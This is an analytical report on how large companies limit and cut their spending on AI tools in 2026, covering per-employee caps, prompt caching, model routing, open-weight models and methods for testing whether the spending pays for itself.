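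In August Naga wrote that Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools, while the cost per token had fallen. He said Uber did this without limiting anyone's access, by treating efficiency as "an engineering problem rather than a budget problem". His account omits Uber's cap on employee spending, which was a budget measure even if staff could ask for more. As Rogelberg noted, Naga also did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than earlier in the year. Without that information, the lower cost per token doesn't show whether the total bill went up or down.

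Uber published more figures later that month. Weekly requests by agents had grown 9.4 times since February, while total AI spending had been stable since April, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). The cost per request on the same model had fallen by nearly 34% from its peak in April. That fall alone would let Uber make only about 50% more requests for the same money, so much of the growth must have come before April, when spending was still rising, or come from requests to cheaper models.

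Uber seems to have stopped the growth in its AI costs even though many more people were using the tools, but its spending probably levelled off well above what it had planned. If it spent a year's budget in four months and then held its spending at the average for those months, it would spend about three times its original budget over the year. It is unclear how much the cap helped stop the growth, because Uber introduced it at around the same time as the efficiency measures.

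### What other large companies did

Apple sets daily limits on employees' AI spending. In October it lowered the cap for some engineers from $300 to $200, and it plans to go as low as $100 for some engineering teams, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Many groups outside engineering already have a $100 cap. Tilo (2026), in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*, adds that some teams may get only $25, and that anyone who needs more will have to ask senior leaders.

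The table below converts some of these limits to a month of 20 working days, so that daily and monthly limits can be compared. It also shows how many of the $2.85 coding tasks each limit would cover.

| Limit | Per month | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| US aerospace manufacturer, $250 a month | $250 | 88 |
| Large pharmaceutical company, $500 a month | $500 | 175 |
| Apple, lowest planned limit, $25 a day | $500 | 175 |
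| Stripe and Workday, about $2,000 a month | $2,000 | 702 |
| Uber, $1,500 a month on each of two tools | $3,000 | 1,053 |
| Apple, some engineers, $200 a day | $4,000 | 1,404 |

Even after the cut, these Apple engineers may spend more than an Uber engineer with two tools. But they can reach $4,000 a month only by spending $200 every working day, whereas an Uber engineer can spend a month's allowance in a week.

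Microsoft moved in stages. In May it reportedly began to cancel most of its direct licences for Claude Code, about six months after it had opened access, and told engineers to use GitHub Copilot's command-line tool instead (Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, cites The Verge for this). The change moved work to one of Microsoft's own products. By July every division had a token budget, and the default model for internal use was a cheaper one from OpenAI. TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* quotes an email in which Jay Parikh, an executive vice president, told staff that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for". (Tokenmaxxing is slang for using as many tokens as possible.)

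Microsoft sets budgets by division, so a manager can still let one engineer spend thousands if others spend less. Microsoft also reportedly cut its internal spending on Claude by more than a third from a projected annual bill of over $1 billion. The cut is measured against a forecast, so spending may not have fallen from the year before.

Walmart limits employees' use of Code Puppy, an agent it built for work such as spreadsheets and presentations, in tokens rather than dollars. *Walmart caps usage of an AI tool for employees after high demand* (Kang, 2026) reports that use was once unlimited, but each employee now gets a fixed number of tokens. Walmart's technology chief, Suresh Kumar, told the Financial Times that use had "really skyrocketed". A token limit is simple, but it gives staff no reason to choose a cheaper model if the tool offers several. At the list prices in the first section,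 the same number of tokens costs 40 times as much with Claude Opus 5.5 as with Claude Haiku 5.5.

AT&T has limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, one person there told The Information. Adobe is ending unlimited access to Claude, 404 Media reported, citing leaked material. Neither report gives an amount, so it's hard to say how strict the limits are.

Amazon first scrapped KiroRank, a leaderboard that had led some staff to waste tokens. It scored employees on their use of Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, and they could earn internal badges. One employee told 404 Media that they had started cheating after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

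Amazon disputes part of this story. A spokesperson said that employees built KiroRank as a test version, that it was never an approved tool, and that Amazon does not measure performance by AI use, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a manager can press someone to use more AI even if no company policy requires it.

The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Amazon now counts "normalized deployments", meaning useful AI-generated code. It still wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Staff could game that target too, but one short question a week would be enough and would cost almost nothing, whereas a leaderboard sets no limit on how much they can use to raise their rank. The top user on a similar leaderboard at Meta used about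 280 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost about $240,000 at the average cost per token of the agent run in the first section.

Scrapping a leaderboard is probably the least disruptive control. It removes the reason for some of the most wasteful use without restricting people who need a lot of tokens for their work.

### Where the savings come from

A few employees usually account for most of a company's AI bill, so at a company with 1,000 staff, a limit of, for example, $1,500 per person a month would affect only a few of them.

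| Group | Staff | Spending each | Bill without a cap | Bill with a $1,500 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 700 | $100 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Regular users | 250 | $1,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Heavy users | 50 | $8,000 | $400,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | $720,000 | $395,000 |

The cap cuts the bill by 45%. The whole saving of $325,000 comes from 5% of the staff, and the other 950 employees are unaffected. If the cap applied to each tool separately, as it does at Uber, and the heavy users split their work between two tools, the bill would be $470,000.

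The exact level of the cap matters little within a wide range, and then suddenly matters a lot.

| Cap per person | Staff it restricts | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 50 | $470,000 |
| $1,500 | 50 | $395,000 |
| $1,000 | 50 | $370,000 |
| $500 | 300 | $220,000 |

Lowering the cap from $1,500 to $1,000 saves only another $25,000. Lowering it to $500 saves a further $150,000, but it restricts 250 more people, who were spending fairly ordinary amounts. A company should therefore look at how its own spending is distributed before it sets a cap, because a limit copied from another company could easily restrict many employees whose spending is ordinary.

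Whether the $325,000 was waste depends on what those 50 people were doing. The cap cuts each person's AI use by $6,500 a month, which is 24% of their pay if they earn as much as Uber's median engineer, about $27,500 a month. Taking pay as a rough measure of what their work is worth, the company loses money on the cap if the extra tokens made them more than 24% more productive than they would be with $1,500 of AI use, and saves money otherwise. The extra tokens may well be worth less per dollar than the first $1,500, because people presumably start with the most useful work.

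In practice the 50 will be a mixture. Suppose half run agents that produce nothing of value, and the other half get work worth twice what the extra tokens cost. The cap saves $325,000, but it also stops 25 people from doing work worth $13,000 each, or $325,000 in total, so the company gains nothing. If the company looked at what the heavy users were doing and stopped only the waste, it would save $162,500 and lose no useful work. Checking only 50 people seems well worth a manager's time.

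The size of a bill doesn't show whether an employee is using AI productively or wastefully. The founder of an infrastructure company told Orosz about an employee who wasted about $10,000 in a week through a caching mistake, which the employee then fixed. At a healthcare company, an engineer spent $1,400 in a day on one long Claude Code session, and the manager was happy because the team was handling far more traffic with the same number of people. Faros AI, a software company, wrote in a blog post that Tilo quotes that high spending may reflect complex work, but may also come from "repeated failed attempts" or unnecessary use of expensive models.

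Gateway logs can help tell these apart. A low share of cached input would have pointed to the caching mistake, and an agent that runs the same failing test 40 times leaves a record. Logs are less useful for judging whether a feature was worth building.

Under a cap with exceptions, everybody stops at $1,500, and heavy users with a good reason ask for more. If the 25 productive users all get approval, the bill is $557,500, the same as if the company had stopped only the waste. But this depends on the right people asking. An engineer who finds the request tiresome may do less instead, and a manager may approve every request to avoid arguments.

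### How caps fail

Employees reach low caps quickly. A finance company with about 2,000 staff planned strict limits of around $100 per user, but people used up that amount in three to five working days. At the aerospace manufacturer, some heavy users spent $250 in four days. At first they could not ask for more, so they had no budget for the rest of the month. Both companies have since loosened their rules or plan to. A cap that most serious users reach in the first week does little to separate waste from useful work.

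People also find ways around a cap. If a company pays for Microsoft 365, its staff can use the standard Copilot chatbot without drawing on their AI allowance. Some plan and draft there first, then use metered tokens on Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Huang and colleagues call this gaming the system, but it seems mostly harmless because the company has already paid for the chatbot. The drawback is any time staff lose copying text between tools.

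Personal accounts are more worrying. Willison used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI but paid each just $100, because both sell individuals subsidised plans that large companies can't buy. An engineer who has reached the cap could get another $1,000 worth of tokens for $100 of their own money, which is tempting if a deadline is close. The company's bill would look smaller, but its code would pass through an account it can't see or control, perhaps on terms its lawyers never agreed to. It is hard to know how common this is, because the gateway doesn't record it.

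Caps also make people needlessly cautious. Agrawal and colleagues write that engineers at Databricks "stopped rationing" after the company replaced its old limit, which suggests that some had been holding back well before they reached it. A finance department can see how much money a cap saved but not how much work was lost, because lost work doesn't appear on a bill.

Managers sometimes want employees to limit their AI use. The aerospace manufacturer's managers think larger budgets would lead staff to automate things they shouldn't, such as writing emails. Huang and colleagues find this naive and expect email to become more automated anyway. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of AI demand, and may be inclined to favour more use. But the managers are also only guessing unless they measure the quality of the emails and the time spent writing them.

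### The case against hard caps

Databricks makes the fullest argument against hard caps. Wendell and colleagues drew on the company's own experience and on conversations with Stripe, Coinbase, Uber and Ramp, and found that every company they spoke to often kept a complete cut-off as a last resort. They argue that engineers who lose access to AI tools mid-month become far less productive, and that discouraging the biggest spenders is self-defeating because at least some of them are the people who have gained most from AI.

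The Databricks finding seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found hard caps at most companies, but the samples were different. Databricks spoke to a few technology companies that adopted AI early, while Huang and colleagues' larger sample included manufacturers, banks and an airline. People also use the word "cap" loosely. Uber has a $1,500 limit but grants exceptions, so one person could call it a hard cap and another could say that Uber hardly ever cuts anyone off.

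TNW's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reported in June that Databricks had unlimited AI budgets, but the company also has a monthly maximum that only a manager can raise. The same looseness may explain how both can be true. The highest tier is "effectively unlimited", so perhaps anyone with a good reason can get as much as they need. Databricks also sells the gateway that runs its system of limits, so it has a commercial interest in persuading other companies that a simple cap is not enough.

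According to LeadDev, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase found that 91% of its engineers never reached their caps, and that the few who did were often the most productive. The writer, who works for a company that sells help with AI costs, concludes that a cap is the wrong response. The 91% figure doesn't support that conclusion, since the cap in the worked example nearly halves the bill even though 95% of staff never reach it. The finding about productivity matters much more, but "often" could mean a third of the engineers who reached their caps or nearly all of them, and whether the cap was a good idea depends on which.

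Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-management software company Box, told The Information, "We never had leaderboards," so the company had not encouraged "the wrong thing". His argument is against tokenmaxxing rather than caps, but it suggests that a company that never rewarded waste has less of it to remove and may not need a strict limit. Huang and colleagues similarly blame the troubles at Uber and Meta on poor incentives and lax oversight.

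About half of the 15 companies Orosz spoke to had decided not to limit spending for now. Most of them had briefly considered it, but didn't want to cut costs before they knew how the tools affected productivity. This is reasonable for a few months if the company is measuring the results, but a company that wanted to avoid the problem would give the same reason.

Wendell and colleagues recommend making it harder to spend in steps. Engineers first see what they are spending as they work, then have to confirm that they want to continue, and later need approval. One of the steps at Databricks is downshifting, in which an engineer who passes a limit continues with a cheaper model. Workato took a milder approach, keeping access open but turning its twice-weekly AI training sessions into lessons on saving money.

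In the worked example, each heavy user could spend $1,500 on the usual model and do the remaining $6,500 worth of work on a model that costs a tenth as much. That work would cost $650 per person, and the company's total bill would be $427,500. The company would keep 90% of the saving from the hard cap, and nobody would have to stop working. This assumes the cheaper model can do the work in about the same number of tokens, which is likely for routine code changes and much less likely for the hardest problems.

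## Doing the same work at lower cost

A company can also cut its AI bill by paying less for each task, without stopping anyone's work. It can reuse text that the model has already processed, send less text, switch to cheaper models or negotiate better terms. The coding task from the budget forecast uses 1.5 million input tokens and 30,000 output tokens and costs $2.85. It shows roughly what each method saves and how it can fail.

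### Prompt caching

Caching cuts the cost of the task from $8.25 to $2.85. It doesn't make the answers worse, because the model works from the same text either way.

The discount depends on how the agent's software arranges each request. A request normally starts with fixed instructions and descriptions of the agent's tools, followed by the history of the work. *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that the seller reuses stored text only if the new request begins with exactly the same text. A program that put the current time at the top of every request would lose the discount on everything below it. Stored text also expires, so an engineer who resumes work after a long break may pay full price for the whole history.

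Some sellers add a surcharge for storing text. If it were a quarter of the input price, storing a million tokens would add $1.25 and each later reading would save $4.50. A single reuse would cover the surcharge, but caching text that the agent never needs again would add to the cost.

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that caching significantly cut costs for all four models tested in 500 agent sessions, which were leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Storing only the fixed instructions cut costs and improved speed most consistently.

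Some companies were getting little of this discount. The Decoder reported that Coinbase raised the cached share of its input from 5% to 60%. In the example, that change would cut the cost of a task by 47%, from $7.91 to $4.20. Coinbase also said it had cut its AI spending "nearly in half" while using more tokens, according to a passage from The Information quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Precarious Times* (2026). But it had also made cheap open-weight models its default, so it's hard to tell how much of the saving came from caching.

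### Shorter context

Long sessions are expensive even with caching, because agents keep re-reading their history. At the illustrative prices, the 100-round agent run in the first section would cost $7.64. Two runs of 50 rounds would cost $5.17 in total, which is 32% less. Coinbase therefore tells its developers to start a fresh session for each new task. The saving shrinks if the second session needs many rounds to relearn the code.

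Agents can also shorten a session without ending it through compaction, which replaces the old history with a summary. Uber, which also caches prompts, triggers compaction at 400,000 tokens even for models that accept a million, according to Orosz. The summary can leave out something the agent needs later, such as a fix it has already tried. Compaction also changes the start of the request, so the next call loses much of the cache discount.

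Wendell and colleagues report that Databricks cut its generated tokens and the associated costs by almost 50%, with no loss of quality, by adjusting its agent software and cache settings. It removed unnecessary calls to the model and stored less text in the cache.

A company can also ask for less output. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and sellers charge for that text. The software company UiPath told The Information that it had saved more than 90% on some tasks by instructing models to think less. This method couldn't save nearly as much on the coding task, because output accounts for only $0.75 of its $2.85 cost. Halving the output would cut that cost by 13%, and too little thinking could make the agent fail and start again.

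### Cheaper models by default

Many employees choose the most powerful model for everything. Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain says users default to Anthropic's Opus even for writing emails, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*. Accenture's *AI is on your P&L* (2026) estimates that only 10–20% of tasks in large companies need a top or near-top model.

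Changing the default model costs almost nothing, but it doesn't always work. When Accenture made a mid-priced model the default in one of its systems, a large share of employees still picked the strongest one. The security company Zscaler instead assigns models by role, giving its lawyers and marketers lighter models than its engineers.

A company needs to know which cheap models are good enough for its own work. Uber, which tests models every week on real tasks, found that a code review cost at most $0.30 with an open-weight model and between $0.50 and $2.50 with a leading closed one. Newer models aren't always better value. Databricks found that Opus 5.0 cost more than Opus 4.8 in its comparison.

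Some work doesn't need a language model. The drug company Novo Nordisk found that Excel was cheaper and more reliable than Claude for analysing some old clinical-trial data. AT&T, the US telecoms company, found seven uses, most of which involved sorting things into fixed categories, that it could move to conventional machine learning.

### How a router chooses a model

A router is software that sends each request to the cheapest model expected to handle it. An early system, FrugalGPT, tried a small model first and moved on to larger ones if the answer looked inadequate. Many later routers try to predict which model will suffice before running any of them.

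Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, give the usual rule. The router picks the cheap model if

chance that it succeeds − λ × its cost > chance that the dearer model succeeds − λ × the dearer model's cost

where λ (lambda) converts dollars into chances of success. Suppose a cheap model solves 80% of tasks at $0.57 each and the dearer one solves 95% at $2.85. The extra 15 percentage points cost $2.28, so the dearer model is worth using if a solved task is worth more than $15.20.

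Estimating the chances of success is the hard part. *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway* (Mathur, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains how the router that Databricks sells does it. A small, fast model reads the task description and labels which part of the system has to change, whether the request includes code or an error message, how the software is failing, how contained the fix looks and what kind of project it is. The router starts from a mid-sized model and uses these labels to move to a larger or smaller one.

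Routing works less well when the description is vague. Developers often begin with a symptom or a rough intention, and the router picks a model for the session based on that first message. They also reuse sessions, so the model may not suit later requests.

Son and colleagues' router decides later, after a cheap model has worked on the problem for three rounds. In these rounds, agents typically look for the right files and reproduce the fault. A predictor trained on earlier runs then uses the record to estimate whether the cheap model will succeed. If the estimate is too low, a more expensive model starts again from the original description, because the cheap model's reasoning might lead it into the same mistakes.

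The researchers tested this on real software problems, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the more expensive one. They scored it from 0, no better than mixing the two models at random, to 1, matching the more expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. The router scored 0.78, compared with about 0.63 for a version given only the description. These scores don't translate directly into dollars, because the researchers assumed a fixed cost per run. *TurnCost* (2026) criticises several routing papers for ignoring cache discounts in this way.

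Switching models mid-session can cost more than it saves, because the new model has none of the history in its cache. Suppose the history is 100,000 tokens long and the next step needs a 500-token answer. That step would cost about 6 cents with the model already in use. With a model at a fifth of the price, it would cost about 10 cents, because the whole history would be billed at the new model's uncached rate. Mathur and colleagues therefore keep one model for the whole session, although the agent can still give separate pieces of work to other models.

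### What routing saves

In the example, a company might send 60% of its coding tasks to a model that costs a fifth as much.

| How the company runs its tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| One model, no caching | $8.25 |
| One model, with caching | $2.85 |
| 60% of tasks on the cheaper model | $1.48 |
| The same, with a tenth of those redone on the dearer model | $1.65 |

Even with the repeated work, the average cost is 42% lower than without routing. But that figure leaves out the time people spend on failures. For every 100 tasks, the company saves about $120 and has to redo six. If its engineers cost as much as Uber's median engineer, about $27,500 for 160 working hours, the saving disappears once each failure takes seven minutes of an engineer's time. Routing is therefore much safer where automated tests can catch a bad result.

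Measured savings vary a great deal. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reviews the results of an influential router trained on people's preferences between answers. The router cut costs by 73% on a test of conversation while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score, but on school mathematics problems it saved only 33% and kept 87% of the score. A company using the router also has to reset its threshold whenever the price gap between the models changes. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines the risk that routers favour the stronger model and cost more than they need to.

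The evidence least favourable to routing comes from *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten routing methods on the same data. Several recent ones, including the commercial router OpenRouter, neither beat the best single model nor reliably cut costs at the same accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair to routers because the researchers chose the best single model after seeing all the results, which a company can't do.

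Sellers of routers report better results. According to Orosz, Factory claims savings of 20–25%, and Not Diamond, whose technology OpenRouter uses, claims about 30%. Mathur and colleagues found that their router beat every individual model on Databricks' internal tests and cost 35% less per task than Opus 5. On public tests, it matched Opus 5 and cost 56% less.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from comparing routing with different starting points. Routing looks very good compared with using the most expensive model for everything. But if a single mid-priced model could do all the work in the example at half the price, each task would cost about $1.43, less than the $1.65 with routing. A company should therefore look for a cheaper default model before it pays for a router.

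### AT&T and Accenture

Mark Austin, an AT&T vice president, told The Information that the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks fell by as much as 56%, and quality by 2%, after the company began using a router from LiteLLM, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). Orosz's newsletter presents this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, but Austin was describing the largest saving on certain tasks. The quality figure is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that every answer was very slightly worse or that one task in 50 failed, and the failures would take up much more of engineers' time.

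AT&T itself claims larger savings. In *The Tokenomics Equation*, Markus (2026), the company's chief data and AI officer, writes that AT&T is reducing AI costs by "as much as 90%" with a router that takes caching into account, but gives neither a baseline nor a measure of quality. VentureBeat had reported savings of up to 90% from Markus's team when AT&T was using far fewer tokens, and attributed them to a different change, in which large models direct smaller ones. Tan (2026), in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, reports that by September the savings were up to 80% compared with earlier in the year.

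Austin said in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* that AT&T's use rose from about 8 billion tokens a day last year to more than 45 billion, while its costs stayed relatively flat. Its cost per token must have fallen by roughly 82%. Routing, caching, open-weight models and lower market prices all contributed to that drop, so routing alone may have reduced the cost by much less.

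Accenture says one of its internal platforms processes about 8.7 trillion tokens a week at roughly a sixth of what leading models would cost. The platform routes tasks between models and runs on machines that Accenture owns, so the saving doesn't come from routing alone. Accenture doesn't report the quality of the results or say whether that figure includes the cost of the machines, electricity and staff. It probably wouldn't have bought that many tokens at full price, so the comparison probably overstates how much it saved.

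*CFOs are hitting a ‘cost wall’ on AI* (Estrada, 2026) attributes the result to a system called AI Token Navigator. Accenture (2026) sells the system to clients as a set of seven tools for measuring, routing and limiting AI use, so the figure also serves as advertising.

### Discounts for waiting and for committing

For work that can wait, a company can use batch processing, submitting many requests together and getting the answers later. The seller can then run them when its machines are less busy and charge less. If the discount were half, a $10,000 job to sort a million old customer complaints would cost $5,000. Batches suit work that needs one call per item, but an agent that works for 50 rounds would have to wait 50 times.

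Large customers can also negotiate. The food company Mars chose Google's Gemini for about 62,000 employees because Google agreed to a flat fee per seat for most of them, The Information reported. Other buyers commit to a minimum spend in return for a lower price, which can limit how much they save by cutting their use later. Suppose a company commits to pay $8 million a year for tokens that would cost $10 million at list price. If routing then cuts its needs by 42%, the remaining tokens would cost $5.8 million at list price, but the company still owes $8 million. The industrial technology firm Ralliant and the software company PagerDuty are pushing for one-year deals with AI providers so they can leave sooner.

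### Running open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run it. A company can pay a hosting firm by the token, much as it would pay an AI lab, or run the model on machines it rents or owns.

With its own machines, the company pays for time rather than tokens, so the cost per token depends on how busy the machines are. Suppose a rented server costs $20 an hour and can process 40 million tokens an hour. At full load, a million tokens cost $0.50, far less than the average of $1.86 in the coding task. But employees do most of their AI work during office hours. If the server is full for 40 hours a week and idle for the other 128, a million tokens cost $2.10. The company could lower that cost by running less urgent work at night and on weekends, or by renting the server only when it needs it.

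Pinterest, the image-sharing service, says that open models cost it less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones, and that they perform better for its purposes because it can train them further on its own data. The figure is for a narrow, high-volume product, which should keep Pinterest's machines busier than an office's coding agents would. It is unclear whether the figure includes the cost of the extra training.

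AT&T is moving its older AI uses to open models first. Austin says these models are about six to ten months behind the best closed ones, so they should be able to handle anything AT&T has been running for more than a year. That work accounts for about a quarter of the company's tokens. Some of the instructions may need rewriting for the new models, and somebody has to check that the results are still good enough.

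### Competition from cheaper models

Many of the most popular open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Jerry Tang, whose company Atlas Cloud sells access to models, told Tan that some are 80% to 90% as powerful as OpenAI's and Anthropic's for as little as 20% of the price. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy AI cut its inference costs by 90% when it switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek. Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models.

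Open models accounted for 58% of US use on OpenRouter in August, up from 10% a year earlier, Tan reports. OpenRouter is a marketplace for models from many sellers, so it attracts customers who compare prices, and it doesn't record what large companies buy directly from the labs. The 58% also measures tokens rather than spending. If open models cost a fifth as much per token as closed ones, they would account for only about 22% of spending.

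Politics limits the use of Chinese models. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, on its trade blacklist in 2025, and some developers worry about data security, according to Quartz (2026). A company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send data to the model's maker. AT&T still avoids Chinese models and uses open ones from Google, Meta and Nvidia, so the labs would face cheaper competition even if American customers stopped using Chinese models.

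The labs have responded with cheap models of their own. In October, Anthropic priced Claude Haiku 5.5 at roughly a tenth of its predecessor's price, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026). This may keep customers from leaving, but those who switch from a more expensive Claude model pay Anthropic less per token.

### Less revenue from the same work

The 1,000 engineers in the budget forecast generated a monthly bill of $855,000. With routing, their employer would pay about $496,000 for the same finished tasks. If the cheaper model belongs to another seller, the original lab would receive $393,000, a fall of 54%, and the other seller would receive $103,000. Token use would still rise by about 6% because some tasks run twice, assuming both models use the same number of tokens per task.

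Doing the same work with a smaller model may require less data-centre capacity, since smaller models usually do fewer calculations per token. The price doesn't show how much less, because it also includes the seller's profit. Caching and shorter context reduce both the computing and the bill. A negotiated discount lowers the lab's revenue but doesn't change the amount of computing required.

Moving to open models also shifts some spending to different firms. AT&T developed its own telecoms model from Google's open-weight Gemma, using dedicated chips rented through Microsoft. A cloud operator can therefore earn money from a customer's move even if the labs lose sales.

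AT&T plans to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models flat in the coming years, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. If AT&T raised open models' share of its token use from 40% to 65% and the labs' prices stayed the same, its total token use could grow by 71% without AT&T paying the two labs more, though data centres would still process the extra tokens.

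## Testing whether AI spending pays for itself

Caps and cheaper models lower the bill, but a company can still lose money on what it spends. To check whether AI pays for itself, the company has to compare its cost with the value of the extra work. The easiest first step is to convert the bill into hours of work.

### The break-even sum

Suppose an engineer costs an employer $120 an hour, including salary, benefits and overheads, and uses $1,500 worth of AI a month, which is Uber's limit for one tool.

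break-even hours = monthly AI spending ÷ hourly cost of the employee

The AI has to save 12.5 hours of a 160-hour month, or about 8%. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts from earlier sections.

| Monthly AI spending | Hours it must save | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| $40, a former Anthropic business seat | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| $855, the engineer in the budget forecast | 7.1 | 4.5% |
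| $1,500, Uber's limit for one tool | 12.5 | 7.8% |
| $4,000, the most some Apple engineers may spend | 33.3 | 21% |
| $28,000, one of Microsoft's heaviest users | 233 | 146% |

At $40 almost any benefit is enough. At $28,000, the employee has to do the work of about two and a half people.

This calculation averages all the spending, so it can hide a loss on the last part. If the first $500 saves 15 hours and the next $1,000 saves only five, the total of 20 hours is well above the 12.5 needed to break even. But the extra $1,000 bought only $600 worth of time, so the company would do better with a budget of $500.

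A coding task that uses $2.85 of tokens breaks even if it saves about a minute and a half of an engineer's time, after subtracting the time spent checking the result. Suppose a successful task saves 30 minutes of writing and engineers accept six out of ten, so the average saving is 18 minutes. If each check takes ten minutes, the company gains eight minutes a task, worth $16. If each check takes 17 minutes, it gains one minute, worth $2, and loses money because the tokens cost $2.85.

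### Where the saved hours go

An engineer with $1,500 a month to spend could run about 526 of these tasks, and checking each one for ten minutes would take 88 hours, more than half of a month's working hours. Programmers usually submit finished code as a pull request, a package of changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compares five coding agents on public projects, reports that each pull request from GitHub's Copilot already goes through several human reviews.

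Some accepted work also turns out to be faulty. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 changes that agents had written to make software run faster and that project maintainers had accepted. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. The sample is small, but the result is a warning to any company that counts accepted changes as finished work.

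Some of the evidence on rework is favourable. In popular projects, *Not All Agents Are Equal* found no more signs of security weaknesses in agents' pull requests than in people's, and no more follow-up work per line. People may have given the agents easier jobs, which would make these results look better. The odds that a project later reversed a change ranged from half the baseline for the best agent to 31% above it for the worst, so a company needs to test the tool it uses.

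Outside programming, a good result is often harder to recognise. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two newest ones named in the title, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can still save time if somebody only has to finish its draft, but the time spent finishing it should be counted against the saving.

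Even good code may have to wait for people to test, approve and release it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains after these steps in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

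| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI's output and the human work that follows it are poor substitutes for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input is useless without more of the other. The estimate here is 0.25. If code and human effort both start at 1 and have equal weight (a simplification), the model becomes:

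output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Under these assumptions, a company that has already doubled its code has little to gain from buying more tokens to write code, and would do better to speed up testing and release. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that managers could start by making teams smaller and moving people to the later stages.

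Some of the extra work isn't worth doing. The number of new apps in the largest app stores rose, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Sophia Velastegui, a former Microsoft executive, said in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* that most people automate tasks they dislike rather than those most valuable to the company. One technology chief told Axios that employees were using AI models to check the weather. At Accenture, internal data suggested that much of the unnecessary use, such as converting PDF files into plain text, came from staff who weren't engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *The AI tokenmaxxing party is crashing over spiraling costs*.

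Finally, useful work doesn't always become profit. An engineer who saves 12.5 hours still draws the same salary, so the company gains only if it gets more valuable work in return or needs fewer people. Higher sales may not be enough either. Estrada reports that a retailer using an AI recommendation engine to advise customers in a handful of stores had higher sales, but also a monthly cloud bill in the millions. If the bill were $2 million and the retailer kept 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it would need about $6.7 million of extra sales a month to cover it.

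### Running a test inside a company

A company that gives everybody a new tool on the same day can't easily measure the tool's effect, because output might also rise after a reorganisation or with an easier batch of work. A staggered rollout avoids much of this problem. The company randomly chooses which teams get the tool first and compares them with the teams still waiting.

effect = change in the teams with the tool − change in the teams still waiting

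Suppose 20 teams of eight engineers each finish 40 pieces of work a month. Ten teams get $1,500 of AI per engineer each month from January, and their average rises to 46. The other ten don't get it until April, but their average rises to 42 while they wait. The AI therefore adds four pieces of work a month per team, rather than six. It costs each team $12,000 a month, or $3,000 for each extra piece. If engineers cost $120 an hour and work 160 hours a month, each piece costs the waiting teams about $3,660, so the AI just about pays for itself.

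Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. If the change in output typically varies by eight pieces from team to team, the true effect could be anywhere from roughly −3 to 11 pieces. Most companies would need more teams or several more months to detect a gain of 8%. A small company may never be able to detect it, and might do better to time a few common jobs carefully.

Many engineers now refuse to work without AI, so it is hard to find a comparison group that doesn't use it. A company can instead compare different AI budgets, for example by giving half its teams $500 per person and the other half $1,500. This also tests whether the extra spending pays for itself, which is a more practical question because few companies are deciding whether to give up AI altogether.

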